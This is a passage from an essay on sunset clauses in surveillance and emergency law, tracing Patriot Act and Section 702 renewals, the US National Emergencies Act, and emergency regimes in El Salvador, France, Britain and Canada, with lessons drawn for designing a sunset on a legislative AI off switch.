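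Lauenroth replies that Berman mistakes correlation for causation. In Lauenroth's view, a catastrophe makes Congress pass an excessive law, and legislators who suspect they are overreacting add a sunset. Congress also overreacts without sunsets. The authorization to use force after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had no end date, and only one member of the House voted against it. The authorization for the war in Iraq a year later had no end date either.

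These two cases show that Congress can grant sweeping powers without a sunset. A sunset might still make some laws harsher, because a law that passed with one might otherwise have passed in a milder form. To settle that, researchers would have to compare the drafts that legislators were willing to accept with and without an end date. Lauenroth is probably right about the days after a major attack, when almost any security law can pass. Berman's argument seems more plausible for a closely contested proposal, where a few doubtful legislators decide the outcome. Creating an AI off switch in calm conditions might well be such a case.

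Lauenroth relies mainly on Section 702 to assess whether sunsets correct bad laws, and says its renewals brought new privacy protections and led the government to release documents about how it used the power. A leading website for national security law published five articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018 and 27 in 2023, when the law was due to expire. But 2018 was an unusually quiet year to compare against, because Congress had renewed the law that January. Lauenroth concedes that leaks, investigations and revelations of abuse started the most prominent public debates about surveillance, though an approaching deadline gave calls for reform more weight.

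Berman and Lauenroth disagree partly because they have different kinds of presidential influence in mind. A sunset weakens the veto, but it does much less to limit a president's ability to select which intelligence to release, warn of attacks and blame legislators for the next one. If those warnings keep 51 of the 100 seats in favour, the power is renewed and the loss of the veto makes no difference. This fits the history of the Patriot Act, the main American surveillance law after September 11. Congress renewed most of its expiring provisions in 2006.

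Temporary laws often expire. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* summarises research on the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Most of those in the study expired, which counts against the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. The study also casts doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation.

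The Knesset figures cover temporary laws in general, many of which may have lapsed because nobody needed them any more. Emergency powers are harder to end because an executive often wants to keep them. To find out how often a sunset ends a power that would otherwise have survived, a researcher would have to look for powers that lapsed against the executive's wishes while more than a third of legislators still supported them.

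## Surveillance sunsets: the Patriot Act and Section 702

Section 702, which requires American companies to hand over foreigners' communications, lapsed on 12 June 2026, although the White House wanted to keep it and nearly half of the House members who voted supported an extension. The government estimates that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The older sunsets in the Patriot Act have a weaker record. For several years, Congress renewed one of that law's powers while the public did not know what the government was using it for.

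Both laws amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Congress passed FISA after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had long spied on people in the United States because of their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear the government's applications in secret. The government must normally show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Patriot Act loosened several of these rules within weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire on December 31, 2005.

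### Fourteen permanent powers and three temporary ones

Congress started on the first renewal early. Caroline Lynch, former chief counsel of the House subcommittee that handled these laws, writes in Lawfare that both houses passed bills in July 2005. A dispute over gag orders on people who receive FBI demands for records then delayed the final text, and Congress needed two short extensions. In March 2006 the Senate approved the renewal by 89 votes to 10. The renewal made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, and with that much support they would have survived with or without a sunset.

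Three powers stayed temporary. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who keeps changing phones. Section 215 let the government demand business records. The "lone wolf" rule, from a 2004 law, let it target a foreigner suspected of terrorism without linking that person to any group. Congress added the rule because of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents had detained in August 2001. The agents wanted to search his laptop but thought they could not show that he was connected to a foreign power.

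Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, traces what happened to the three powers afterwards.

| Passed | New end date | Form of the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | Short extension |
| February 2006 | March 2006 | Short extension |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Full renewal, with changes |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | Part of a defence spending law |
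| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | One year, no changes |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | Three months, no changes |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | Part of an unrelated small business bill |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | USA Freedom Act, after a one-day lapse |
| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Short extension |

Several of these renewals gave legislators little chance to consider the powers on their merits. In December 2009, the extension was part of the defence budget bill, so members who wanted to end roving wiretaps would have had to vote against the budget. On 26 May 2011, with the powers due to expire at midnight, the Senate put a four-year extension into a small business bill and passed it by 72 votes to 23. The House passed it at 7:56 pm. President Obama was abroad, so a machine signed the bill for him, the first time a US bill had been signed this way.

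The lone wolf rule is the clearest sign that the renewals involved little evaluation. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not yet used the rule in any investigation, but Congress renewed it six more times. Supporters could answer that an unused rule had harmed nobody and might still be needed. Supporters of an AI off switch could make the same argument at every renewal, no matter how long the switch had gone unused.

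### A secret meaning for "relevant"

Before 2001, FISA let the government demand records from only four kinds of business: transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms. The government also had to give specific facts suggesting the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things", and the government only had to state that it wanted them for an authorized investigation. In the 2006 renewal, Congress tightened this standard by requiring the government to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to the investigation.

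That same year the government began using Section 215 orders to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The National Security Agency (NSA) had started bulk collection soon after September 11 without relying on Section 215, so the orders gave an existing programme a new legal basis.

In an ordinary investigation, "relevant" telephone records would be those of a suspect and perhaps the suspect's contacts. The government argued that its method of searching required all the records. Analysts might learn a terrorist's phone number next March and want to know whom that person called this year. Nobody knows today which calls those will be, so the agency has to collect and keep records of every call. On this view, the whole collection is relevant because some small part of it will be. The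 surveillance court accepted the argument. But the same reasoning would cover almost any large set of records, such as every hotel booking or bank transfer in the country, so the relevance requirement no longer did much to limit what the government could collect.

The court's interpretation was secret, and Congress renewed Section 215 four more times while that interpretation was in force. Members could attend classified briefings, but Lynch writes that the work of the oversight committees does not usually inform the rest of Congress very well. Sanchez (2015) reports that Representative James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, later called the programme a "gross invasion of privacy" that went far beyond what Congress had meant to authorize. Voters could not have learned from reading the statute that the government was collecting their call records.

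They found out in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. The court found the authority claimed by the NSA entirely unprecedented, according to an opinion article in Time.

The law professor David Cole argued in Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* that it took both the sunset and Snowden's disclosures to reform Section 215, which Congress had renewed seven times since 2001. Lynch dislikes sunsets but agrees that the deadline helped. The reform came two years after the first leaks, and she thinks that without an end date Congress might have kept arguing and left the programme intact.

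The appeals court's ruling complicates this a little, since judges might have ended the programme even if Congress had done nothing. But Congress could have responded by openly authorizing bulk collection, and some senators were trying to renew the section unchanged. Cole's argument therefore seems right, and it reveals a weakness in sunsets for any secret power. This sunset worked because of a disclosure that was a crime under American law, and a legislature can't rely on such a disclosure before each renewal.

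### The USA Freedom Act and the expiry of 2020

The House Judiciary Committee approved the reform bill, the USA Freedom Act, by 25 votes to 2, according to The Nation's *Here’s What’s Wrong With the USA Freedom Act*. The full House passed it by 338 to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew Section 215 without reforms. After ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate, all three temporary powers expired on 1 June 2015. The next day the Senate passed the House bill unchanged by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it.

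The president supported the reform, so the veto played no part in this outcome. The sunset mattered because it kept McConnell, the majority leader, from blocking the reform through his control of the Senate's agenda. If Section 215 had been permanent, he could have preserved it by never scheduling a vote on the House bill. Because the section was due to expire, delay would end the power he wanted to save, so accepting a reformed version was better for him than losing it entirely.

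The act required each Section 215 order to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. An order could no longer cover everyone in a state or every customer of a phone company. For terrorism investigations, Congress allowed a somewhat wider search of phone records. In Liu's example, Alice calls Bob, and Bob calls Charles. An order naming Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. The government first had to show the court a reasonable suspicion that the named number was associated with a foreign power, or its agent, engaged in international terrorism.

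Peter Swire, a former member of Obama's surveillance review group, wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the act was the biggest pro-privacy change to American intelligence law since 1978. Even under the narrower phone programme, phone companies sent the NSA records it had no authority to receive. The agency announced this in June 2018 and said it was deleting three years' worth of data. By March 2019, newspapers were reporting that it might give up the programme.

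The House voted on 11 March 2020 to end the phone programme and renew the three powers with new limits. The powers expired four days later. In May the Senate also voted to renew them, but it amended the bill. The House asked for negotiations on 1 June, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. The law went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, including the list of four kinds of business.

A grandfather clause keeps the powers in force for investigations that began before 15 March 2020 and for possible offences that took place before then. It has no end date, so agents who opened an investigation of a long-lived terrorist organization in 2016 could keep using Section 215 against it for decades, even to obtain newly created records.

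### Section 702 and its renewals

The surveillance that Section 702 now governs began after September 11, when the Bush administration collected international communications in bulk without going through the surveillance court. This became public in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court approved a version of the programme in January 2007 but decided in May that the court, not the government, must judge each target. The administration complained that this took too many resources and left gaps in its intelligence.

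Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, a temporary law lasting about six months. It lapsed in February 2008 after a 15-day extension and a failed attempt at a second. Congress replaced it with Section 702 that July. Under Section 702, the court approves general procedures for up to a year at a time, and agencies can then choose foreign targets abroad without a separate order for each. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

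Congress has never made Section 702 permanent. It renewed the section in December 2012, January 2018 and April 2024, each time with a new end date. Obama signed the 2012 renewal shortly before the law was due to expire. Congress has also mainly changed the section when renewing it, as supporters of sunsets would hope. In 2018 it restricted the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and in 2024 it banned it.

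But supporters of a surveillance power can also use a renewal to expand it, as Congress did in 2024. It added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. It also required more companies to cooperate, and the requirement now covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt.

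### Counting searches for Americans

When an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect the message too. The FBI can later search the stored messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) reports that agents had looked up people charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, people involved in the 2020 George Floyd protests and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. These disclosures dominated the 2024 renewal debate. A proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

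Congress instead adopted weaker rules, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence summarizes in its annual statistical report (ODNI, 2026). FBI employees must actively choose to include Section 702 data in a search. Before looking up an American, they must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may no longer search the data purely for evidence of ordinary crimes.

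The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). ODNI attributed the fall in 2024 largely to changes connected with the new law, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. But the number had already halved in 2023, before the law passed. The FBI introduced its own accountability procedures that year, and Congress later wrote them into the statute. The FBI had a reason to improve its record because Section 702 was up for renewal, but it also faced bad publicity and pressure from the surveillance court.

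The FBI counts an identical search only once, however many times its staff run it, so 7,413 is closer to the number of different searches than to the total number run. The figure covers December to November and excludes searches by other agencies. A comparison with 2021, when the FBI reported 2,964,643 searches, would be misleading, because much of that total came from large batches of searches for possible victims of foreign cyberattacks.

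People also disagree about the 2025 rise in the FBI's searches for Americans. The number rose about 34 percent, but ODNI described it in its report as having "slightly increased", and the FBI did not explain the rise in its letter to Congress. The share of searches that returned any Section 702 information fell from about 38 percent to 28 percent. Multiplying these rates by the totals gives roughly 2,100 successful searches in each year, so the FBI looked for more Americans in 2025 but apparently found information about no more of them. This is only an estimate, because a repeated search counts only once, even if it returns something the second time.

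The fact sheet gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the searches that officials reviewed. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches, about 80 broke the rules. Supporters of a warrant requirement would object even to the other 7,300 or so, because the FBI approved them itself. The figures show that the FBI searches far less than it used to, but not whether a judge would have allowed the searches that remain.

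### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump asked for an 18-month extension without changes, but members of both parties wanted new privacy protections. Congress postponed the deadline to 12 June. After Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to extend it.

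On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), seven Democrats voted for it, 19 Republicans voted against it, and 15 members did not vote. Eleven changed votes would have given the bill a majority. Those votes could have come from the Republican opponents, some of whom wanted a warrant requirement, or from the Democrats protesting against Pulte, so neither cause alone explains the result.

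Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said that Trump had to reverse his choice of Pulte before good-faith negotiations could resume. The appointment affected who would oversee the agencies using Section 702, though not the wording of the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the law, said that Pulte could in theory look up Americans, and compared this to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Hours after the vote, Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director, but Section 702 still lapsed.

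### Why collection continued

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the provision lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition rule keeps every existing order, authorization and directive in effect until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the surveillance court approved another year of collection in March 2026, about a month before the original deadline, though the order is still secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, more than nine months after the lapse.

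Some legislators doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, feared that companies would lose their protection against lawsuits, and Himes said that no court had tested the theory that collection could continue. The transition rule addresses Crawford's worry by extending that protection to any directive still in force. Companies can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but the court can order them to obey and hold them in contempt if they refuse.

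A 2008 precedent partly answers Himes. After the Protect America Act expired, the government asked the surveillance court to make a company comply with a directive issued under the act. The act had a similar transition rule, and the court held that the directive remained in force and that the court still had the power to enforce it. A higher court upheld the decision without discussing whether the surveillance court still had that power.

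If Congress does nothing before the existing orders run out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. The surveillance court has eleven judges, so if every target from 2025 required its own order, each judge would have to decide about 87 applications a day, including weekends. The agencies would therefore have to drop most of their targets or find another legal basis for watching them.

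On 6 June, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorize surveillance that the lapse would otherwise prevent. This is a weakness of statutory sunsets, because a president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress and need not give it an end date. A sunset in FISA also cannot end surveillance that rests on an executive order alone. Cole (2014), in *Recommendations to Reform Foreign Intelligence Programs*, told Congress that this was apparently the case for many of the NSA activities revealed since 2013.

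### The attempt to restore it

Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hope to revive it through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA have asked Congress to restore the law, while more than 25 civil society groups have urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill.

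Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January. Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, predicts "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year, so he wants to renew the law before his own party takes over (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, opposes renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

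Renewing Section 702 through the defence bill would repeat the method used in December 2009. Members could then reject Section 702 only by rejecting the whole bill, so the power could return without a majority ever voting for it separately. A stricter sunset clause could require a separate vote on each renewal. But a later Congress could drop that requirement in the same bill that renewed the power.

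### What the end dates achieved

Sunsets gave opponents of surveillance most of their bargaining power. Without a sunset, McConnell could probably have blocked the USA Freedom Act, and the government would have had less reason to accept new limits on FBI searches in 2024. Sunsets were much less effective at exposing abuses. Congress renewed Section 215 four times without exposing the bulk collection of phone records, and legislators can't correct a practice that most of them, and nearly all of their voters, don't know about.

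None of these powers ended because Congress decided the country no longer needed them. In 2020 both houses wanted a renewal but could not agree on its terms, and in 2026 a dispute over an appointment helped defeat an extension that might otherwise have passed. Critics could fairly call this an arbitrary way to end a power. Its defenders could reply that legislators should be able to withhold a dangerous power when they distrust the person about to control it.

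An AI off switch with a sunset could also lapse shortly before it was needed. A legislature might let the authority expire because it distrusted a new key holder, and a crisis might follow a month later. A transition rule like the one in Section 702 would offer some protection, since that rule gave Congress nine months to renew the lapsed surveillance authority before collection had to stop. But grandfather clauses encourage a last-minute rush for orders. To limit that rush, a transition period for a pause power should have a fixed final date and should not allow anyone to start a new pause after the authority has expired.

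## Emergency declarations that must be renewed

Congress has to pass a law to extend Section 702, but a president can extend a national emergency by signing a short notice once a year. Other countries give this decision to a legislature, and in El Salvador the legislature has to decide every month. In the table, a renewal is any decision that kept a power in force past a deadline, including votes against ending it early.

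| Power | Interval | Who renews | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year | The president | 47 | In force |
| El Salvador's state of exception, 2022 | 30 days | Legislature, at the government's request | 57 | In force |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | Two to seven months | Parliament | 6 | Ended in 2017; main powers moved into ordinary law |
| Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act, 1922 | One year, later five | Northern Ireland's parliament | About 6 | Permanent from 1933; repealed in 1973 |
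| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974, and its successors | Six months, later one year | Parliament | More than 20 | Replaced by a permanent law in 2000 |
| British control orders, 2005 | One year | Parliament | 6 | Replaced by a milder system in 2011 |
| Canada's preventive arrests and investigative hearings, 2001 | Five years | Parliament | 0 | Expired in 2007; restored in 2013 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Six months, with expiry after two years | House of Commons | 3 | Mostly expired in 2022 |
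| World Health Organization's Covid recommendations, 2020 | Three months | Director-general | 12 | Ended in 2023 |

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, Senator Charles Mathias discovered that the government was using an emergency declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee then found four outdated emergencies still in effect, which gave the president access to hundreds of powers, including seizing property and imposing martial law. The *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2024), Senate testimony by a director at the Brennan Center, describes how this led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

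The act does not define an emergency, so the president has wide discretion to declare one. A declaration unlocks more than 130 powers in other laws. The president must publish it, name the powers he intends to use and report the spending to Congress every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress also required itself to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, and gave itself the power to end one at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign.

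The Supreme Court removed the second check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House had overruled the judge by passing a resolution on its own. The Court held that Congress can't change anyone's legal position this way, because a measure with the force of law must pass both houses and go to the president. Congress then amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, a majority that Diamond (2026) calls effectively insurmountable in *One Emergency After Another*.

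The yearly expiry survived, but it is a weak sunset, since renewal takes only the president's signature.

### Forty-seven renewals

The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. President Trump renewed it on 3 November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the extra year in one sentence: relations with Iran are not yet normal, and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981. Another emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, is renewed separately each year.

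The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 active emergencies in early 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declared by June of that year, which means many have ended. Of the 32 declared up to August 2001, 23 have ended, including those over South Africa, Nicaragua and Panama, and presidents were still renewing eight. No president seems to have ended or renewed the remaining one, declared in 1980.

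Some of these endings changed very little. An emergency protecting Russian payments for uranium expired in June 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one in 2012 covering the same property. The 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but it then continued.

Presidents have also used emergency declarations to keep regulations in force after the statute behind them expired. Between 1983 and 2001, they declared six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" when the export control statute, which Congress had given an end date, lapsed. Trump renewed the sixth of these in August 2025, seven years after Congress had passed a permanent export control law. A sunset on an AI off switch would be just as easy to avoid if whoever held the switch could also declare emergencies under a broader law.

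Presidents renew newer emergencies just as easily. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Diamond notes that he extended it a year later without further explanation.

### Votes to end an emergency

For most of the act's history, Congress did not hold the six-monthly votes. It first voted to end an emergency in 2019, after Trump declared one to fund a wall on the Mexican border. Congress had just declined to provide the money, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recounts. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of the 286 votes needed. A second attempt that year also ended in a veto.

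One such resolution has become law. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid emergency a month earlier than he had planned.

The act also includes a fast track to stop party leaders from blocking votes on resolutions they dislike. A committee must report a resolution within 15 calendar days, and a floor vote must follow three days later. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that a minority can use these deadlines to force a vote. House Democrats had this option after Trump declared emergencies in February 2025 to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

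In March 2025, the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that each day for the rest of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of the act, as quoted in National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. A resolution introduced the next morning would normally have reached the floor by the end of the month, but under the rule the committee's 15 days never began to run. According to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026), this protected the February tariffs until 3 January 2026. In April 2025, the House again stopped counting days, through 30 September.

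The Senate passed a resolution to end the emergency over Canada, but the House did not take it up. Senators complained in a letter published by Senator Tim Kaine's office that the House had voted four times for a rule blocking votes on such resolutions.

The arrangement broke down on 10 February 2026, when the Speaker tried to extend it until 31 July. The Washington Times (2026) reports that several Republicans objected to undermining their own authority again, and the extension failed 214 to 217. The next day the House took up the resolution on Canada, with one hour set aside for debate (Congressional Record, 2026), and passed it 219 to 211. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) called the result largely symbolic. With the same turnout, overriding a veto would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution received. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in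 Trump's Canada Tariffs* treats the vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents.

The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs later that month, but the emergencies continued. In March Trump renewed the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs, and the Brennan Center's June list does not record an end to the one over Canada.

The calendar rule matters beyond tariffs because it let a simple majority of one chamber suspend a deadline set by statute. Each house controls its own procedure, so a majority can avoid a duty to vote by a certain day. If the law had instead made the emergency lapse unless Congress voted for it, stopping the calendar would have been much less useful, because the power would have ended if no vote was held.

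Under Goitein's proposed reform, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and every renewal would need another vote. Lawmakers from both parties have supported similar bills. One version, the *Article One Act* (Office of Representative Chip Roy, 2026), dates from June. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January will therefore need a two-thirds majority to override him, which earlier majorities lacked.

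### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador already has the rule Goitein wants, with the shortest renewal interval in the table. Its constitution lets the legislature suspend certain rights for 30 days, and the suspension ends unless the legislature passes a new decree. The legislature passed the first such decree on 27 March 2022, after a surge of killings in which more than 80 people died. Police could then hold suspects for 15 days, instead of three, before bringing them to a judge.

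The 57th extension of El Salvador's state of exception runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). By the end of it, the 30-day measure will have lasted four years and nine months.

The extensions pass by wide margins. The 56th received 57 votes in the 60-seat legislature, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026). President Nayib Bukele's party holds 54 of the seats. Ackerman's top threshold of 80 percent would require only 48 votes, so requiring rising majorities would not have stopped any renewal under the present legislature. The process is also quick. *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (Parada, 2026) describes the legislature passing the government's September decree by an abbreviated procedure.

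The grounds for the emergency have weakened. In 2022 the government could point to dozens of murders in a weekend. By September 2026 its stated reason was that the authorities had detected conduct linked to gangs. Bukele's supporters can answer that murders have fallen steeply because of the emergency and would return without it. Nobody can test this while the emergency continues. The emergency is also popular, so the renewals probably reflect what many voters want as well as Bukele's control of the legislature.

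### France's emergency after 2015

French law allows the government to declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and extending it requires a law passed by parliament. The government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. The emergency let officials confine people to their homes and search houses without a judge's approval.

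On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency by six months, the fourth of six extensions.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but parliament had just passed a law that gave officials milder versions of the emergency's main powers. They could confine a suspect to a town instead of a home, and they needed a judge's permission to search a house. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones. Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent that month.

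The French emergency ended after two years, but its powers moved into ordinary law, so the length of the emergency doesn't show how long the powers lasted. France gained something from the change, because judges now check the searches and the confinement is less severe. However, a suspect can now face these measures when there is no emergency.

### "Temporary" laws in Northern Ireland and Britain

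Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act in 1922, during the violence that followed the partition of Ireland. The act let the minister of home affairs take any steps he thought necessary to preserve order, and ministers used it to imprison people without trial. It was supposed to last a year. Parliament renewed it every year until 1928, then extended it for five years, and made it permanent in 1933, although the violence had largely ended a decade earlier. The act was aimed mostly at the Catholic minority, whose representatives could never outvote the Unionist Party's majority. The British Parliament repealed the act in 1973, after taking over the government of Northern Ireland.

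In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act was in force. It allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and ministers to ban people from Great Britain. Parliament had to renew it every six months. A 1976 replacement needed renewal only once a year, and Parliament passed further versions in 1984 and 1989. For much of the 1980s and early 1990s, the Labour opposition voted against renewal, but the government had the votes to pass it every time. In 2000, under a Labour government, Parliament replaced the temporary laws with a permanent one.

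### How Parliament debated renewals

Renewal is supposed to make legislators look again at a power once the panic has passed. The British record on this is poor. In 2001 Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial, subject to renewal. When the House of Lords debated the renewal in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister proposing it. The next system, control orders, let ministers impose curfews and other restrictions on suspects. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders in 2006. Ten years later, a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to keep their successor for another five years.

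These figures come from the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, which gives two reasons why the debates were so short. Parliamentary procedure often limits them to an hour and a half, and the government gives members so little information that they have little to discuss. In 2009 Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords that she could not support a change with security implications after a short debate that left members uninformed about the current threat. In the 32-minute debate, Richard Arkless, a new member of the Commons, said he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked over the past five years but had not.

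The way Parliament writes the clauses is partly at fault. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, point out that several British and Canadian clauses require both houses to approve an extension but do not require anyone to examine whether the power works. They recommend tying each renewal to a proper review, for instance by an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature.

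The Coronavirus Act of 2020 came with reports every two months, but the first six-monthly debate lasted about 90 minutes. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, complained that the reports contained minimal detail and did not address the act's effects on human rights.

Molloy and colleagues conclude that it may be unfair to blame sunset clauses when an emergency power continues, because a clause that forces legislators to decide has worked as intended and the failure lies in their review. This is reasonable up to a point, but the clause and the review are hard to separate. A government that wants its power renewed usually controls the information and time available for debate, so it has little reason to improve either.

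### Deadlines that held

Legislators have sometimes let emergency powers expire. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) notes that English laws suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, lasted five months on average between 1689 and 1777. The American Sedition Act of 1798, which criminalised some criticism of the government, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency. His successor, Thomas Jefferson, had opposed it.

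After September 11, Canada's parliament let the police arrest people to prevent a terrorist attack, and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions at investigative hearings. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless each house voted to extend them. The Conservative government, which held a minority of seats in the House of Commons, asked for three more years. The opposition parties defeated its motion on 27 February, with the Liberals voting against powers they had created when they were in government. The powers expired on 1 March.

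The authorities had barely used these powers, so the opponents could argue that the country was managing without them. The authorities had sought one investigative hearing, in the case of the 1985 Air India bombing, and had made no preventive arrests. The powers stayed expired for six years. By 2013 the Conservatives had a majority, and parliament restored both with a new five-year sunset.

The UK Coronavirus Act also expired largely on schedule. The Commons voted to continue it in September 2020 (330 to 24), March 2021 (484 to 76) and October 2021. Most of its remaining provisions expired in March 2022, two years after it became law, though ministers extended a few on courts and sick pay for six months. But the lockdowns in England rested mainly on a permanent public health law from 1984, which is still in force, so the government could let the act expire and keep the power to close businesses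 and confine people to their homes.

Prospect described Scotland's version as having an absolute limit of 18 months. In June 2021, about three months before that limit, the Scottish Parliament passed a new law extending most of the powers by another six months. An absolute limit in a statute can stop ministers from renewing a power, but the legislature can still change the statute.

When the director-general of the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, he also issues temporary recommendations to governments, for example on travel. They lapse after three months unless he extends them, and a committee of experts advises him each time. During Covid he extended them about every three months until May 2023, when the committee advised ending the emergency.

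The regulations also say that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second yearly World Health Assembly after the emergency began. For Covid, that limit fell in May 2021, but the recommendations continued for two more years. The polio emergency began in 2014 and was still in force eleven years later. Renewal can become routine even when experts review new evidence every few months. The harm is limited because governments are free to ignore the recommendations.

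### Who controls the renewal

The interval between renewals explains very little of this difference. El Salvador votes most often and has the longest run of renewals, while Canada's powers expired at their first deadline, after five years. The quality of information does not explain it either, since Canadian legislators had almost no record of the powers' use to examine. Better information might still have improved the terms of renewal in Britain, where legislators asked for it and did not get it.

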